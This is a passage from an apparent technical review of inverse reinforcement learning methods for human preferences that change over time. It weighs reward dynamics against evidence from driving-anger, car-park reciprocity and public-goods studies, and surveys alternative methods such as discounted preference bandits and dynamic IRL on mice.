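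For hierarchical queries, the thesis still uses volume removal. It mentions that information gain could replace it, but reports no experiment. The change would be simple, since information gain needs only the probabilities of the four answer pairs, which the program already computes. With information gain, the program could also choose the query that reveals most about the switching weights alone, but averaging over the reward weights would take more computation.

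Another remedy in *Asking Easy Questions* is to let people answer "about equal". Identical videos then no longer get the highest volume-removal score, because the program can predict the answer. In the simulations, this improved volume removal, but the program still learned faster with information gain.

### Results with simulated drivers

Basu and colleagues tested their method on simulated people whose true weights they knew, averaging each result over five people. They measured success by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, averaged over the program's samples. Alignment is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

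One test compared active selection with picking queries at random from the same database. The simulated people had no randomness in their behaviour. They always entered the more likely mode and chose the more likely option. The dissertation gives the alignment after 600 queries:

| How the program chose queries | Reward weights, mode 1 | Reward weights, mode 2 | Switching weights |
|---|---|---|---|
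| Volume removal | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| At random | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Active selection clearly helped only with the second mode's weights. The other differences are too small to mean much with five simulated people. The flaw in volume removal may partly explain why active selection did not help more, although Basu and colleagues did not test this.

An alignment of 0.60 is not very close. It could mean that every sample is about 53 degrees from the true weights, or that 80% of the samples are exactly right and 20% are exactly reversed, which is the kind of mixture that label switching produces. Alignment also ignores the length of the vectors. In the switching weights, the direction determines which events push the driver towards impatience, and the length determines how strongly. Even a perfect alignment would not tell us whether a cut-in makes the driver impatient 55% or 95% of the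 time.

Another test used simulated people who followed the choice rule and the switching rule, including the randomness in both. Over 2,000 queries, the program learned the weights of both modes and, more slowly, the switching weights, which Basu and colleagues say generally need more queries.

They also varied the probability that the simulated person was in the first mode, between 0.39 and 0.60 in the runs they plotted. The program learned this mode's weights sooner when the mode was more common, because more of the answers came from it. The program assumed a uniform G in every run, so this was also a mild test of what happens when the designer's assumption is wrong.

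Active selection was unnecessary in a simpler test without driving, where the features could take any values. All three sets of weights converged well with random questions answered without mistakes. In a driving scene, the cars' motion limits which combinations of features can occur, so it is harder to find a question that isolates one weight.

### Why the switching weights are hard to learn

We can see the difficulty by rearranging the earlier formula for P(A), where π is the probability of mode 1 after the preceding video and d is the feature difference between the options:

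P(A) = σ(w₂·d) + π × (σ(w₁·d) − σ(w₂·d))

The switching weights affect only π, and the term in brackets multiplies π. If the person would answer a question the same way in both modes, the bracket is zero and the answer gives no information about switching. The program therefore has to learn how the modes differ before it can learn much about what makes the person switch between them.

In the example, a cut-in lowers the probability of being calm by 55 percentage points but the probability of giving way by only 35, because a calm driver sometimes closes the gap and an impatient one sometimes gives way. With the patient and hurried drivers' probabilities of 0.65 and 0.29 instead, the probability of giving way would fall by 20 points.

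### How many queries a person could answer

Each query has five videos. If each video lasts five seconds, 600 queries take more than four hours to watch and 2,000 take about 14 hours, not counting time to think. Few car owners would do that. People's answers might also become careless, and anyone bored or irritated by the questions would not be in the mood that the opening videos were supposed to create.

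Studies with people usually ask far fewer questions. In another driving study in the dissertation, each person answered 20 queries of each of two types. In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people answered six questions per task about a robot's route across a table or through a town. The median correlation between the learned and intended rewards was 0.97 for the table and 0.78 for the town. The comparison gives an idea of how much more data is currently needed to learn reward dynamics, but it isn't direct, because *CRED* used static rewards and a different measure, and its participants were told what to prefer.

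Some of that burden comes from the method and could be reduced. Tung and colleagues' program samples several possible reward functions, computes the best trajectory for each, and searches for the pair with the highest information gain, instead of picking from random videos. It also changes the scene, for example by turning a grass path into gravel, to make the trajectories differ more. A program for reward dynamics could build its comparisons from the likely weights of the two modes and design the opening to provoke a switch. Both changes would make the switching weights easier to infer from the answers, though the search would take more computation.

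Learning also takes many queries because each answer provides little information. Suppose the only unknown about the driver in the example is whether cut-ins affect their mood, and the program keeps repeating the cut-in query from the table. If the driver does react, the program needs about 26 queries on average to raise the probability it assigns to this from 50% to 95%. For the patient and hurried drivers, whose choices are less distinct, it needs about 80. Learning 15 unknown numbers is a much bigger task than deciding between two known possibilities.

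*Asking Easy Questions* includes a rule for when to stop. The designer sets a threshold in bits for each query, and the program stops once no query would provide more information than its threshold. If the designer set the threshold for the cut-in query at 0.05 bits because watching five videos tries the owner's patience, the program would never ask it, since it provides only 0.04.

A program could also start from other people's answers, as Basu and colleagues did in their ten-person study. It then needs fewer questions if a new owner resembles the earlier participants. If the owner reacts unusually to rude drivers, the program will need more answers to learn this.

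The simulations also leave out much of what makes real people difficult to model. Each simulated person had two modes, judged driving by the same five features as the program, and changed mode according to the rule that the program was fitting. Simulated people followed this rule exactly even when reacting to a short video, whereas a real person watching toy cars on a screen may not get annoyed. The tests therefore show that the program can recover the weights, at least roughly, when the model is correct. Basu and colleagues compared active with random query selection, but they did not compare reward dynamics with a static reward, or hierarchical queries with other ways of showing people what happened beforehand.

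## The evidence that people switch in response to others

Reward dynamics assumes that people's preferences change after others treat them well or badly. Basu and colleagues tested this assumption in 2019 with ten participants and did not confirm it. The two reward functions they learned for each participant were similar, and participants' ratings of the resulting driving did not depend significantly on the mode they were supposed to be in.

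### The 2019 user study

The researchers first learned a general model from 50 hierarchical queries. They used it as the starting belief for each participant, so the program already favoured lawful driving before that person answered any queries.

After the learning stage, participants rated new videos. Each rating question began with an opening clip, which was meant to set the person's mode, and went on to five possible continuations. In each continuation, the car drove as well as possible according to a different reward function:

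| Reward function | Noise added to the learned weights (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| The two learned functions, one per mode | None |
| A perturbed version of each | Half the size of the weights |
| One random function | Twice the size of the weights |

With that much noise, a weight in the random function has at least a 31% chance of having the opposite sign from the learned weight. In the perturbed versions, the researchers restricted the weights for staying on the road and avoiding collisions. Basu explains in the dissertation that they wanted people to compare modes rather than lawful and unlawful driving.

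For each continuation, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I would like to ride this car" on a seven-point scale. If people switch, the same person should prefer one mode's driving after some openings and the other mode's driving after others.

The two learned functions received the highest ratings, and the difference from the others was statistically significant. This shows that the program had found driving that people like, but not that it needed two modes to do so. None of the five videos came from a static reward function learned from the same answers, and such a function might have scored just as well.

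Participants sometimes rated one learned function higher and sometimes the other. But ordinary inconsistency would produce the same pattern, and their ratings showed no significant relation to the mode.

### What a difference of 6% to 12% means

To see how far apart a person's two functions were, Basu and colleagues took the average features φ̄ and calculated

(w₁·φ̄ − w₂·φ̄) / (w₁·φ̄)

The result was between 6% and 12% for every participant. Two people whose rewards differ this little on average can still make very different choices.

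The patient and hurried drivers from the earlier example show why. The patient driver scores giving way at −1.2 and closing the gap at −1.8, an average of −1.5. The hurried driver scores them at −1.8 and −0.9, an average of −1.35. The averages differ by only 10%, yet the patient driver gives way 65% of the time and the hurried driver 29%. The hurried driver scores giving way lower and closing the gap higher, so most of the difference cancels out in the average.

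Basu and colleagues also report that each person's two sets of weights had the same general direction but differed somewhat in size. The patient and hurried drivers fit that description too, since both dislike closeness and departing from the target speed. The ratings are therefore better evidence that the study found no switch than the percentages are.

### Could the study have missed a switch?

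Basu and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. One is that only a very small share of possible reward functions produce lawful driving. Most combinations of weights would send the car off the road or into other cars, so the program uses most of its questions to rule these out and has few left to distinguish a calm mode from an impatient one.

This seems plausible given how much data the simulations needed. Fifty hierarchical queries provide 100 answers, or at most 100 bits, for estimating 15 numbers, whereas the simulated drivers answered 600 to 2,000 queries. The shared starting belief could have made things worse, because if the general model had two similar modes, a participant would have had to answer many more questions to distinguish them. The paper does not say how many questions each person answered.

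But the explanation concerns what the program could find, not what people are like. People can become much more or less courteous without breaking the law, because giving way and closing a gap are often both legal.

The other explanation is that the simulation may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, raise a similar concern about driving experiments that resemble a video game seen from above. People in them face no danger, feel no motion and don't see other cars grow larger as they approach. Saikalis and colleagues did make people angry in a simulator, using twelve frustrating events, but their participants were driving and had a whole drive in which to get annoyed. The participants in the 2019 study watched short clips and had nothing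 to lose if another car got in front.

A change of mood could also easily be missed if a linear reward function leaves much of people's driving unexplained, a problem that Basu and colleagues do not mention. Siebinga and colleagues rebuilt an earlier driver model whose reward function has four features, for speed, lane keeping, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. These are close to the features in the 2019 study. When they compared the model with recordings of real motorway traffic, only 40% of its predictions had the right kind of manoeuvre, such as changing lanes or following the car ahead.

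The study was a weak test, so its result is not strong evidence that people never switch. Evidence that they do switch has to come from other sources.

### Anger behind the wheel

Basu and colleagues cite Shinar's 1998 paper on aggressive driving when they discuss the emotions that their simulation may have failed to provoke. Shinar treats aggressive driving as a response to frustration and distinguishes two forms. Hostile aggression, such as swearing at another driver, is directed at the source of the frustration but doesn't save time. Instrumental aggression, such as weaving through traffic or running a red light, gets the driver home sooner, so it may reflect time pressure and not a change of preference, as with the driver who has a train to catch.

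Making drivers angry without delaying them can remove this complication. In *Situational (state) anger and driving*, 15 people drove twice in a simulator, once after recalling an event that had made them angry and once after recalling a neutral one. When angry, they crossed more yellow lights (p < 0.01). They also tended to drive faster, but the difference was not significant. They handled emergencies equally well in both conditions.

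Remembering an old quarrel gave the drivers no information about traffic lights, so it is hard to explain this result by what they had learned. Anger seems to have made them more willing to take a risk, though it might also have made them think the risk was smaller. But no other driver provoked them, so the experiment does not show how driving makes people angry.

Larger collections of studies agree that people drive differently when they are angry or aggressive. *The relationship between aggressive driving and driver performance* (Su, Woodman and colleagues) combined 34 studies of how well people control a car when driving aggressively. According to the University of Warwick's summary (2023), aggressive drivers were about 5 km/h faster on average and made more mistakes, such as not indicating before a lane change. Some participants had been asked to recall angry memories.

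*Do emotional appraisals of traffic situations influence driver behaviour* compares the same simulator drivers across situations, which avoids the differences between people that could explain a contrast between aggressive and non-aggressive drivers. The drivers used the accelerator and brake more extremely in situations where they reported more anger and frustration than in situations where they reported being calm. However, the situations also differed, and an event that makes someone angry may also force them to brake hard.

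The best way around this is to provoke some people first and then observe everyone in the same new situation. *Drivers Display Anger-Congruent Attention to Potential Traffic Hazards* (Stephens, Trawley and Madigan, 2013) used this design with 24 drivers in a simulator. Half of them had a first drive designed to anger them. All 24 then took a neutral drive with hazards they had not met before, such as cars pulling out of driveways and pedestrians crossing where they shouldn't.

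A larger experiment of the same kind tested 96 drivers. On the first drive, oncoming traffic and a slow vehicle ahead kept half of them far below the speed they would have chosen, and they became angrier. On the next drive, these drivers approached hazards less cautiously than the control group and attempted more dangerous overtaking manoeuvres, even in situations unlike the one that had provoked them.

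It looks a lot as if another driver's conduct switched on a mode, but there are other possible explanations. The experimenters had also put the drivers under time pressure, and some may still have felt late. The delayed drivers had learned that slow vehicles in this simulation stay slow, which is a good reason to overtake. That lesson would not explain why they were less careful around hazards, but a change in attention might.

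Techer's *Focused on the source of anger* cites earlier experiments in which angry people took longer to locate things in a picture of a traffic scene and to react to unexpected hazards. Angry drivers also had trouble keeping track of pedestrians who had passed behind another vehicle. A driver who notices a pedestrian late will brake late, even if they care as much as ever about avoiding pedestrians. A program that learned a reward function from this driving would wrongly reduce the weight on safety.

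### What drivers think of each other

Drivers' beliefs about one another also matter. *Interpersonal antecedents of drivers' aggression* applies the theory that people's response to a provocation depends on why they think the other person did it. The study described three frustrating situations to 150 male drivers and measured how hostile they thought the other driver was and whether they preferred an aggressive reaction. Its statistical model also included irritability and competitiveness. A driver who retaliates against someone who seems hostile but forgives someone who seems lost may have the same preference in both cases.

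People also give many reasons for driving aggressively. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Aggressive Driving and Road Rage* (2025) surveyed 3,020 US drivers and held focus groups with 53 people who admitted to aggressive driving. Some wanted to arrive sooner or felt that another car threatened their safety. Others wanted to punish bad driving or teach other drivers how to behave. Punishment may come from a change of mood, but teaching is closer to the tit-for-tat strategy, and responding to a threat only requires a new belief.

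In the survey, the strongest predictor of frequent aggressive driving was how much other drivers in the area drove aggressively. This could be because drivers keep provoking each other, because they have learned the local customs, or because congestion makes everybody drive badly. In *The Slow And The Furious*, Emo, Matthews and Funke (2016) conclude from an experiment with simulated congestion that managing anger may be only a partial solution to dangerous driving, and call for research on how drivers acquire a confrontational style. A lasting confrontational style would be part of a driver's static reward function.

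### Being let in at a car park

The clearest evidence that drivers respond to what others have just done concerns kindness rather than rudeness. In *Indirect Reciprocity and Prosocial Behaviour*, Mujcic and Leibbrandt describe an experiment in a busy shopping-centre car park in Brisbane, where side lanes join a main lane that leads to the exit. An experimenter waited in a car at the last side lane before the exit, and the researchers recorded whether approaching drivers stopped to let the car in. In one condition, another experimenter had just let the approaching driver into the main lane, while in the baseline condition nobody had.

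Of the 157 drivers in the baseline condition, 14.6% gave way, compared with 32.1% of the 159 drivers who had just been let in themselves (p < 0.001). Those who had been let in passed the favour on to a stranger, so they were not rewarding the person who had helped them.

We can translate the effect into the terms of the choice rule if we treat all drivers as alike. Giving way 14.6% of the time corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.146/0.854) ≈ −1.8, and 32.1% corresponds to about −0.7. Being let in therefore raised the relative reward for giving way by about 1.0. For comparison, the patient and hurried drivers differ by 1.5. The same calculation works for each type of traffic:

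| Traffic | Gave way at baseline | Gave way after being let in | Change in reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14.6% | 32.1% | 1.0 |
| Fast-moving | 4% | 20% | 1.8 |
| Slow-moving | 56% | 81% | 1.2 |

The change for all traffic is smaller than for either type because averaging over different situations flattens the choice curve, as it did for the driver with two moods.

The effect also lasted longer than the implemented version of reward dynamics would predict. Drivers who had travelled 68 to 102 metres since being let in still gave way more than 30% of the time. The experimenter drove at 15 to 30 km/h, so covering that distance took between 8 and 25 seconds. If a segment lasts five seconds, the driver's most recent segment would not include the favour, and the model would predict no effect.

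One weakness of the comparison is that every driver in the kindness condition had just waited in a side lane, whereas drivers in the baseline condition might have been on the main lane for a while. Someone who has just waited may sympathise more with another waiting driver, whether or not anybody helped them. A stricter baseline would include only drivers who had waited in a side lane and then got out without help. Mujcic and Leibbrandt did check another possible explanation, which is that drivers who had been let in always had a car close behind them. In the baseline condition, having a car close behind made no significant difference.

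Even if the favour caused the whole effect, it may not have changed what drivers wanted. Mujcic and Leibbrandt think gratitude is a likely explanation, but they can't rule out that seeing someone stop reminded drivers of a social norm, or that drivers follow a rule of stopping for others as long as others stop for them. A reminder changes what a person believes or is thinking about, and the rule could be part of a fixed preference. The researchers also observed each driver only once, so they can't tell whether most drivers became slightly more generous or a few switched completely.

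Another complication is that people take turns. Shirado et al. (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, point out that drivers at junctions often alternate by tacit agreement. They study this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other on a single-lane road and one has to give way. A driver who believes in taking turns will give way at one encounter and go first at the next. The driver in the original cut-in story behaved this way, which requires neither frustration nor a second reward function.

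### Stable rules for answering others

Economists have studied similar behaviour in a more controlled setting, the public goods game. Each player gets some money and decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and shares equally. Suppose there are four players, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of them. A player who contributes one token gets 0.4 back and so loses 0.6, but the group gains 0.6.

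In the "strategy method", players write down in advance how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) cites a 2018 meta-analysis by Thöni and Volk that classified 61.3% of people as conditional cooperators, whose contributions depend on what others give, and 19.2% as free riders, who contribute nothing.

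A conditional cooperator can seem to change while following a fixed rule. Suppose everyone in a group contributes 80% of what the others gave on average in the previous round. If they start at 10 tokens, they will give 8 next, then 6.4, then about 5. An observer might conclude that the players were losing their goodwill, although nobody's rule had changed. Contributions do usually decline in repeated games. A fixed preference for reciprocity, such as the one Rabin modeled, could produce such a rule.

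However, the strategy method can't show that these rules stay fixed during play, because people fill in the whole table at once, presumably in one mood, before anyone has let them down. Some researchers also suspect that confusion about the game shows up as conditional cooperation in the results.

### Players who keep switching

To study what people do as the game progresses, Hausladen and colleagues combined 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people. The games lasted 7, 10, 20 or 30 rounds, and players saw the others' average contribution after each round.

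They first grouped players with similar patterns of play. Their similarity measure can stretch or compress time, so a player who stops cooperating in the third round can match one who stops in the seventh. They then fitted a model with two hidden intentions, one to cooperate and one to defect. The method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, infers a reward function for each intention and the probability of switching between them.

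Some groups mostly kept to one intention, while others moved back and forth so often that Hausladen and colleagues called them "Switchers". A group counted as Switchers if its intention in one round was a poor predictor of its intention in the next, its fitted probability of switching was above 35%, and its more likely intention changed in more than a quarter of rounds. These groups contained 628 people, or 21.4% of all players.

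Switchers' contributions had a correlation of 0.14 with those of their peers, compared with 0.41 for the other types (about 2% of shared variance compared with 17%). If other players' conduct caused the switches, Switchers should be especially sensitive to it, but they were less sensitive than everyone else. The evidence for people with two modes is therefore weaker than it first appears.

A low correlation does not rule out an influence. If some Switchers gave more after others were generous and some took advantage of the generosity, the two responses could cancel out. But these figures provide no evidence that others caused the switches.

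The share of Switchers also fell as games got longer:

| Rounds in the game | Share of players who were Switchers |
|---|---|
| 7 | 41% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 20 | 10% |
| 30 | 0% |

Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people start out uncertain, try both approaches and settle on one if they have enough time. That would be learning, which doesn't require a change in what a person wants. The games came from different experiments, though, so they may differ in relevant ways besides length. Applying the method to the first seven rounds of the 30-round games would help test this explanation. If players are only exploring at first, many should look like Switchers there too.

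### Why a fitted switch is not proof

The model cannot represent a switch provoked by other players. Its probabilities of changing intention form a fixed matrix, like G in reward dynamics, and it has no equivalent of the mode-utility weights β. Other players' contributions can affect what someone does under a given intention, but they can't make a change of intention more likely. The model would fit the same kind of matrix to a player who switches after every betrayal and to one who switches at random.

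It may not even show that there are two intentions. A player might always contribute everything under one intention and nothing under the other, start with either at random, and have a 50% chance of changing before each later round. One choice would then not help predict the next, as with the driver whose mode had a 50% chance of changing between questions, so no amount of data could distinguish this player from one who flips a coin in every round.

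The fitted switching rates for Switchers were between 39% and 48%, close to the 50% expected from coin flips. Hausladen and colleagues argue that such rates indicate a distinct way of making decisions and not noise, but the coin-flipping example suggests that the two are hardest to distinguish when the rate is near 50%. A switching rate of 10% would be more convincing, because coin flips are unlikely to produce long runs of cooperation and defection.

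The overall evidence for a second intention is mixed too. Going from one intention to two gave the largest improvement in the model's predictions of unseen data, but it also raised the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters and is normally better when lower. The groups were also loose. In the 10-round games, they accounted for 29.5% of the variation in people's patterns of play, and about 27% of players were closer to a different group than to their own.

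Another group in the same study is more likely to have changed in response to others. Its members contributed almost everything at first, then abruptly stopped for good. Hausladen and colleagues think they were reacting to something and not just planning for the last round, because they stopped at different points in the game. But they also compare this behaviour to a "grim trigger", a strategy players could plan from the start, in which they cooperate until someone defects and then punish that person for the rest of the game.

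All these players also influence one another. If two people in a group stop contributing at about the same time, one may have provoked the other, or both may have reacted to a third player. To show that another person's behavior causes a switch, an experimenter has to control that behavior.

### An experiment that would show it

A suitable experiment could combine the car-park design with a good driving simulator. The participant drives, and the experimenter chooses at random what happens first. Then a different car signals politely and waits to merge, and the experimenter records whether the participant lets it in. The traffic, the gap and the time left to reach the destination should be the same each time. Five openings would separate the main explanations:

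| Opening | Why include it |
|---|---|
| Nothing unusual happens | Shows how often the person normally gives way |
| A car forces its way in front of the participant | Provides the provocation |
| A traffic light causes the same braking and delay | Shows the effect of lost time without a rude driver |
| A car forces its way in front of somebody else | Gives the same information about local drivers without provoking the participant as directly |
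| The participant lets a courteous car in | Shows whether people refuse because they have already taken their turn |

If being cut off by the rude driver provokes a change of preference, participants should refuse the polite car more often after that than after any other opening. If they refuse it more often after any delay, the cause is probably hurry or irritation at the delay itself. If they refuse it equally often after seeing somebody else get cut off, they may have learned that drivers here are rude. An eye tracker could show whether participants noticed the polite car's signal.

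After some of the drives, participants should also rank finished recordings of similar merges, to separate changed preferences from changed forecasts.

Ten people making one choice each per opening would be too few. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the car park, at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 90 independent choices in each of the two conditions. Repeating the openings with the same people over several days would reduce the number of participants needed, and it is the only way to find out whether individuals switch or only the average shifts.

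Researchers could then fit three models to part of each person's data: a static reward function, two modes with fixed switching probabilities, and reward dynamics. The two-mode model should predict the remaining choices better than the static one if people have lasting moods, whatever the cause. Reward dynamics should do better still only if the openings help predict which mode a person is in.

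## Other ways to learn how a reward changes

Reward dynamics is one of several ways to let a reward function change. All of them have to restrict the change, because a reward that could change freely from one moment to the next would fit any behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a formula that shows why. If the score of each action at each moment is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, the choice rule reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. For example, a driver who gives way with probability 0.82 gets a score of −0.20 for giving way and −1.70 for closing the gap. If the driver behaves differently a minute later, new scores can be calculated to match, so the old scores don't predict what the driver will do.

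Some methods assume only that changes are rare or slow. Others learn a rule for when the reward changes, which may depend on the time, the current mode, the place or everything that has happened so far. In the case of the driver who has just been cut off, a program can react to the cut-in itself only if its rule can take that event into account. Otherwise it has to wait until the driver behaves differently.

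### Detecting a change after it happens

*Inferring Non-Stationary Human Preferences for Human-Agent Teams* (Hughes, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) allows for both drift and sudden changes in a person's reward, and assumes nothing about the cause. Its method applies inverse reinforcement learning to the person's actions, one short window at a time, and uses each result to update a belief about their reward weights. If two successive beliefs are very different, the method infers that the person's intent has changed.

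For example, the program's estimate of the probability that a driver is calm might fall from 0.90 to 0.85. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between probability distributions, would then be about 0.02 bits. If the estimate fell to 0.20 instead, the divergence would be about 2 bits, which is more likely to mean a switch. In a simulated environment, Hughes and colleagues' program tracked changing rewards and identified changes of intent, and a robot teammate could use the program's estimates to improve the team's performance.

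The program can detect a new mood only from the choices the driver makes in it, so it can't use a cut-in as a warning. Merges are usually more than a few seconds apart, so the driver may calm down before the window contains enough of them. A shorter window reacts sooner but raises more false alarms. For example, a calm driver who gives way 82% of the time will still close the gap at two merges in a row about 3% of the time.

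### Forgetting old answers

A program can also keep asking comparison questions and count old answers less. *Time-Varying Preference Bandits for Robot Behavior Personalization* (2024) proposes such a method, called discounted preference bandits. (In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses between options and has to learn their rewards by trying them.) According to the paper, the 2019 model is limited because it represents change as transitions between several separate reward functions. The discounted method has only one set of weights, which can change to any values.

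After t answers, the program's estimate is the w that maximises

Σ γᵗ⁻ˢ × ln P(answer s | question s, w) − (λ/2) × |w|²

The sum runs over all the answers so far, from s = 1 to s = t, and the last term stops the weights from growing too large when there are few answers. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If γ were 1, all the answers would count equally and their order would not matter, as in the static calculation. With a smaller γ, each new answer reduces the weight of all the earlier ones.

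For each pair of videos, the program adds the estimated difference between their rewards to its uncertainty about that difference, then asks about the pair with the highest total. The uncertainty calculation also gives less weight to older questions, so the program returns to topics it has not asked about for a while.

The paper proves a limit on the method's regret, which here means how much less confidently the person can answer the chosen questions than the easiest question available. After T questions about m features, during which the preference changes B times, the total regret grows at most in proportion to

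B × √(m × T)

apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per question therefore approaches zero only if B grows more slowly than √T. Between 100 questions and 10,000, the number of changes may grow by less than a factor of ten. But if someone's mood changes at a steady rate, a hundred times as many questions means a hundred times as many changes, and the bound guarantees nothing.

Low regret doesn't guarantee good driving either. If every pair of videos is available, the easiest question compares the person's favourite manoeuvre with their least favourite. A program could ask many such questions without learning much about the manoeuvres in between.

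In simulations, the paper compared the method with six other ways of choosing questions. In one test, the true weights moved from one random setting to another in nine small steps, 30 questions apart. In another, a driving task, the weights jumped after 100 and 200 questions. The discounted method adapted faster in both. It also did well when the preference stayed fixed, although choosing questions by information gain was about as fast in that case.

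### A driver who switches every ten questions

With γ = 0.98, an answer loses half its weight after about 34 more answers. Suppose a driver is calm for ten questions, impatient for the next ten, and so on. As before, the driver scores giving way 1.5 higher than closing the gap when calm and 1.5 lower when impatient.

At the end of a calm spell, answers from calm spells have 55% of the total weight and those from impatient spells 45%. The program predicts that the driver will give way 53% of the time and infers a reward difference of only 0.13. In the first half of each spell, its estimate has the wrong sign because answers from the previous spell still outweigh the new ones. For this driver, the program does hardly better than it would with a static reward.

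A lower γ shortens the memory. The figures below assume that the program repeats one question, that the answers match their expected rates and that the λ term is negligible:

| γ | Answers until the weight halves | Combined weight of all past answers | Estimated difference after ten calm answers (true value 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 34 | 50 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 10 | 0.63 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 5 | 1.13 |

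With γ = 0.80, the program follows the driver's mood fairly well. But all the past answers together count only as much as five new ones, which is very little information for estimating five weights. The paper's guarantee for the estimated weights also doesn't apply to this driver, whose preference never stays the same for the required ln(1/(1 − γ)) / (1 − γ) questions, which is 196 when γ = 0.98.

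The program also cannot recognise a mood it has encountered before, so it has to relearn the impatient weights each time the driver becomes impatient. A model with modes can store those weights and only has to work out which mode applies.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) analyses a related way to give old observations less weight. Its algorithm observes other learning programs and updates its estimate of their reward in steps of a constant size. Many learning algorithms shrink their steps over time so that the estimate converges, but constant steps let the estimate keep tracking a changing reward. For a simple running average, a constant step of 0.02 gives past observations the same relative weights as γ = 0.98. In the paper's analysis, the reward jumps at random according to a Markov chain, so the chance of each jump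 depends only on the current reward. The algorithm is not given the chain and does not estimate it, so it cannot predict a jump.

### A wine glass on the table

The 2024 paper also tested discounting with people. Nine men in their twenties and thirties compared movements of a robot arm that carried an object over a laptop. The features were the arm's height above the table, its distances from the laptop and the person, and the length of the movement. Halfway through, the researchers put a fragile object, such as a wine glass, in the scene. The participants then agreed more strongly that their ideal movement had changed.

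The comparison method, which gave all answers equal weight, had done best among the existing methods in the simulations. Participants thought the robot's final behaviour matched their wishes better when it had learned with the discounted method, and they found that method's questions easier. Both differences were significant (p < 0.05).

The two methods also chose their questions differently, so it is unclear how much of this came from forgetting. Each method ran for only eight iterations. With γ = 0.98, the first answer would still have 87% of the weight of the last, so discounting could have made much difference only if γ were far smaller.

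The participants may also have wanted the robot not to break anything throughout the study. None of the four features measured the distance to the glass, so the program could respond to the glass only by changing the weights on those four. A robot that can adapt when its designer has left out a feature is useful, but the study doesn't show that people's preferences changed, and no other agent had treated the participants well or badly.

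Ten people took part in a longer study, which ran 30 iterations per method with a simulated ball-throwing robot. They again preferred the results of the discounted method and found its questions easier (p < 0.001). They also answered faster as the study went on, which the paper attributes to people getting used to the robot. Getting used to the robot could change what someone wants from it, but the faster answers could also come from practice at answering questions.

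### Changes on a timetable

Much of the research on learning changing rewards from demonstrations is about mice. Four of the methods use the same recordings of ten thirsty mice, which spent seven hours in a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points. One end point had a port that gave water at most once every 90 seconds.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assume that an animal's reward is a mixture of a few "goal maps". Each map gives every place in the maze a score, and the proportions of the mixture change over time:

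reward of place s at time t = α₁(t) × u₁(s) + α₂(t) × u₂(s)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the maps and α₁(t) and α₂(t) are their weights. The method assumes that each weight changes by a small random amount at every step. Sharing the maps across time reduces the number of unknowns. For 127 places and 20 seconds, a separate reward map for each second would require 2,540 numbers, while two shared maps and their weights require 294.

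The method used 200 similar recordings of the thirsty mice to learn a map with a high reward at the water port and another with a high reward at the entrance, the mice's home. The water mattered more for about the first six seconds, and then home did. Two methods that learned a static reward predicted the mice's movements much less well.

But the weights depend only on the time since the recording began, and all the recordings share them. This suits thirsty mice because they tend to go for water first and return home later. Ashwood and colleagues had to select recordings that followed a similar course, and they say that the method needs over a hundred of them. If a driver were cut off in the second minute of one trip and the twentieth of another, the shared weights would average over those trips.

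Researchers could adapt the method by starting every recording at a cut-in. The weights would then show how drivers' priorities change in the following seconds and how long drivers take to calm down. Recordings that start when another car merges politely would provide a comparison. Researchers would be assuming that cut-ins matter rather than learning it from the data, but they could measure a gradual recovery that two fixed modes would miss.

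Shehab and colleagues also use a timetable, but with sudden changes instead of drift. They look for the smallest number of switches that could explain the behaviour. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the timetable, extending each period until no single constant reward can explain everything in it. It then records a switch and begins another period. They prove that this efficiently finds the smallest possible number of switches.

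The approach has the advantage of not inventing switches when data is scarce. In tests on a simulated five-by-five grid, where the reward switched five times in 50 steps, the program never reported more than five switches. However, it needed an enormous amount of data to find them all:

| Recordings | Average number of switches found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
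| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

The program has to estimate the probability of each of five actions in each of 25 places at each of 50 moments, 6,250 in all. That would take more recordings with switches at the same moments than any driver could provide.

Shehab and colleagues' paper has a second method, which looks for the fewest goal maps instead of the fewest switches. After the researchers added walls to the grid, the rewards this method had already learned gave predictions almost as good as those from the true reward, and better than those from Ashwood and colleagues' method or a static reward. This matters for a car, which has to apply what it learns on one road to many others.

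*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) breaks behaviour down into recurring patterns, then calculates reward weights w(t) from them. These weights can also show when a reward changed, but not what would make it change again.

### Jumps between intentions

A model can let the animal switch intentions at any moment rather than on a schedule. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) does this with hierarchical inverse Q-learning, which Hausladen and colleagues later applied to public goods games. The method fits a reward function for each intention and a fixed matrix of switching probabilities.

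The recordings don't include the intention behind each move, so the program alternates between two steps. It first uses its current reward functions and matrix to estimate the probability of each intention at each moment, then refits the rewards and the matrix as if those probabilities were correct. The first step runs through each recording both forwards and backwards, so a later move can show that the animal had already switched intentions.

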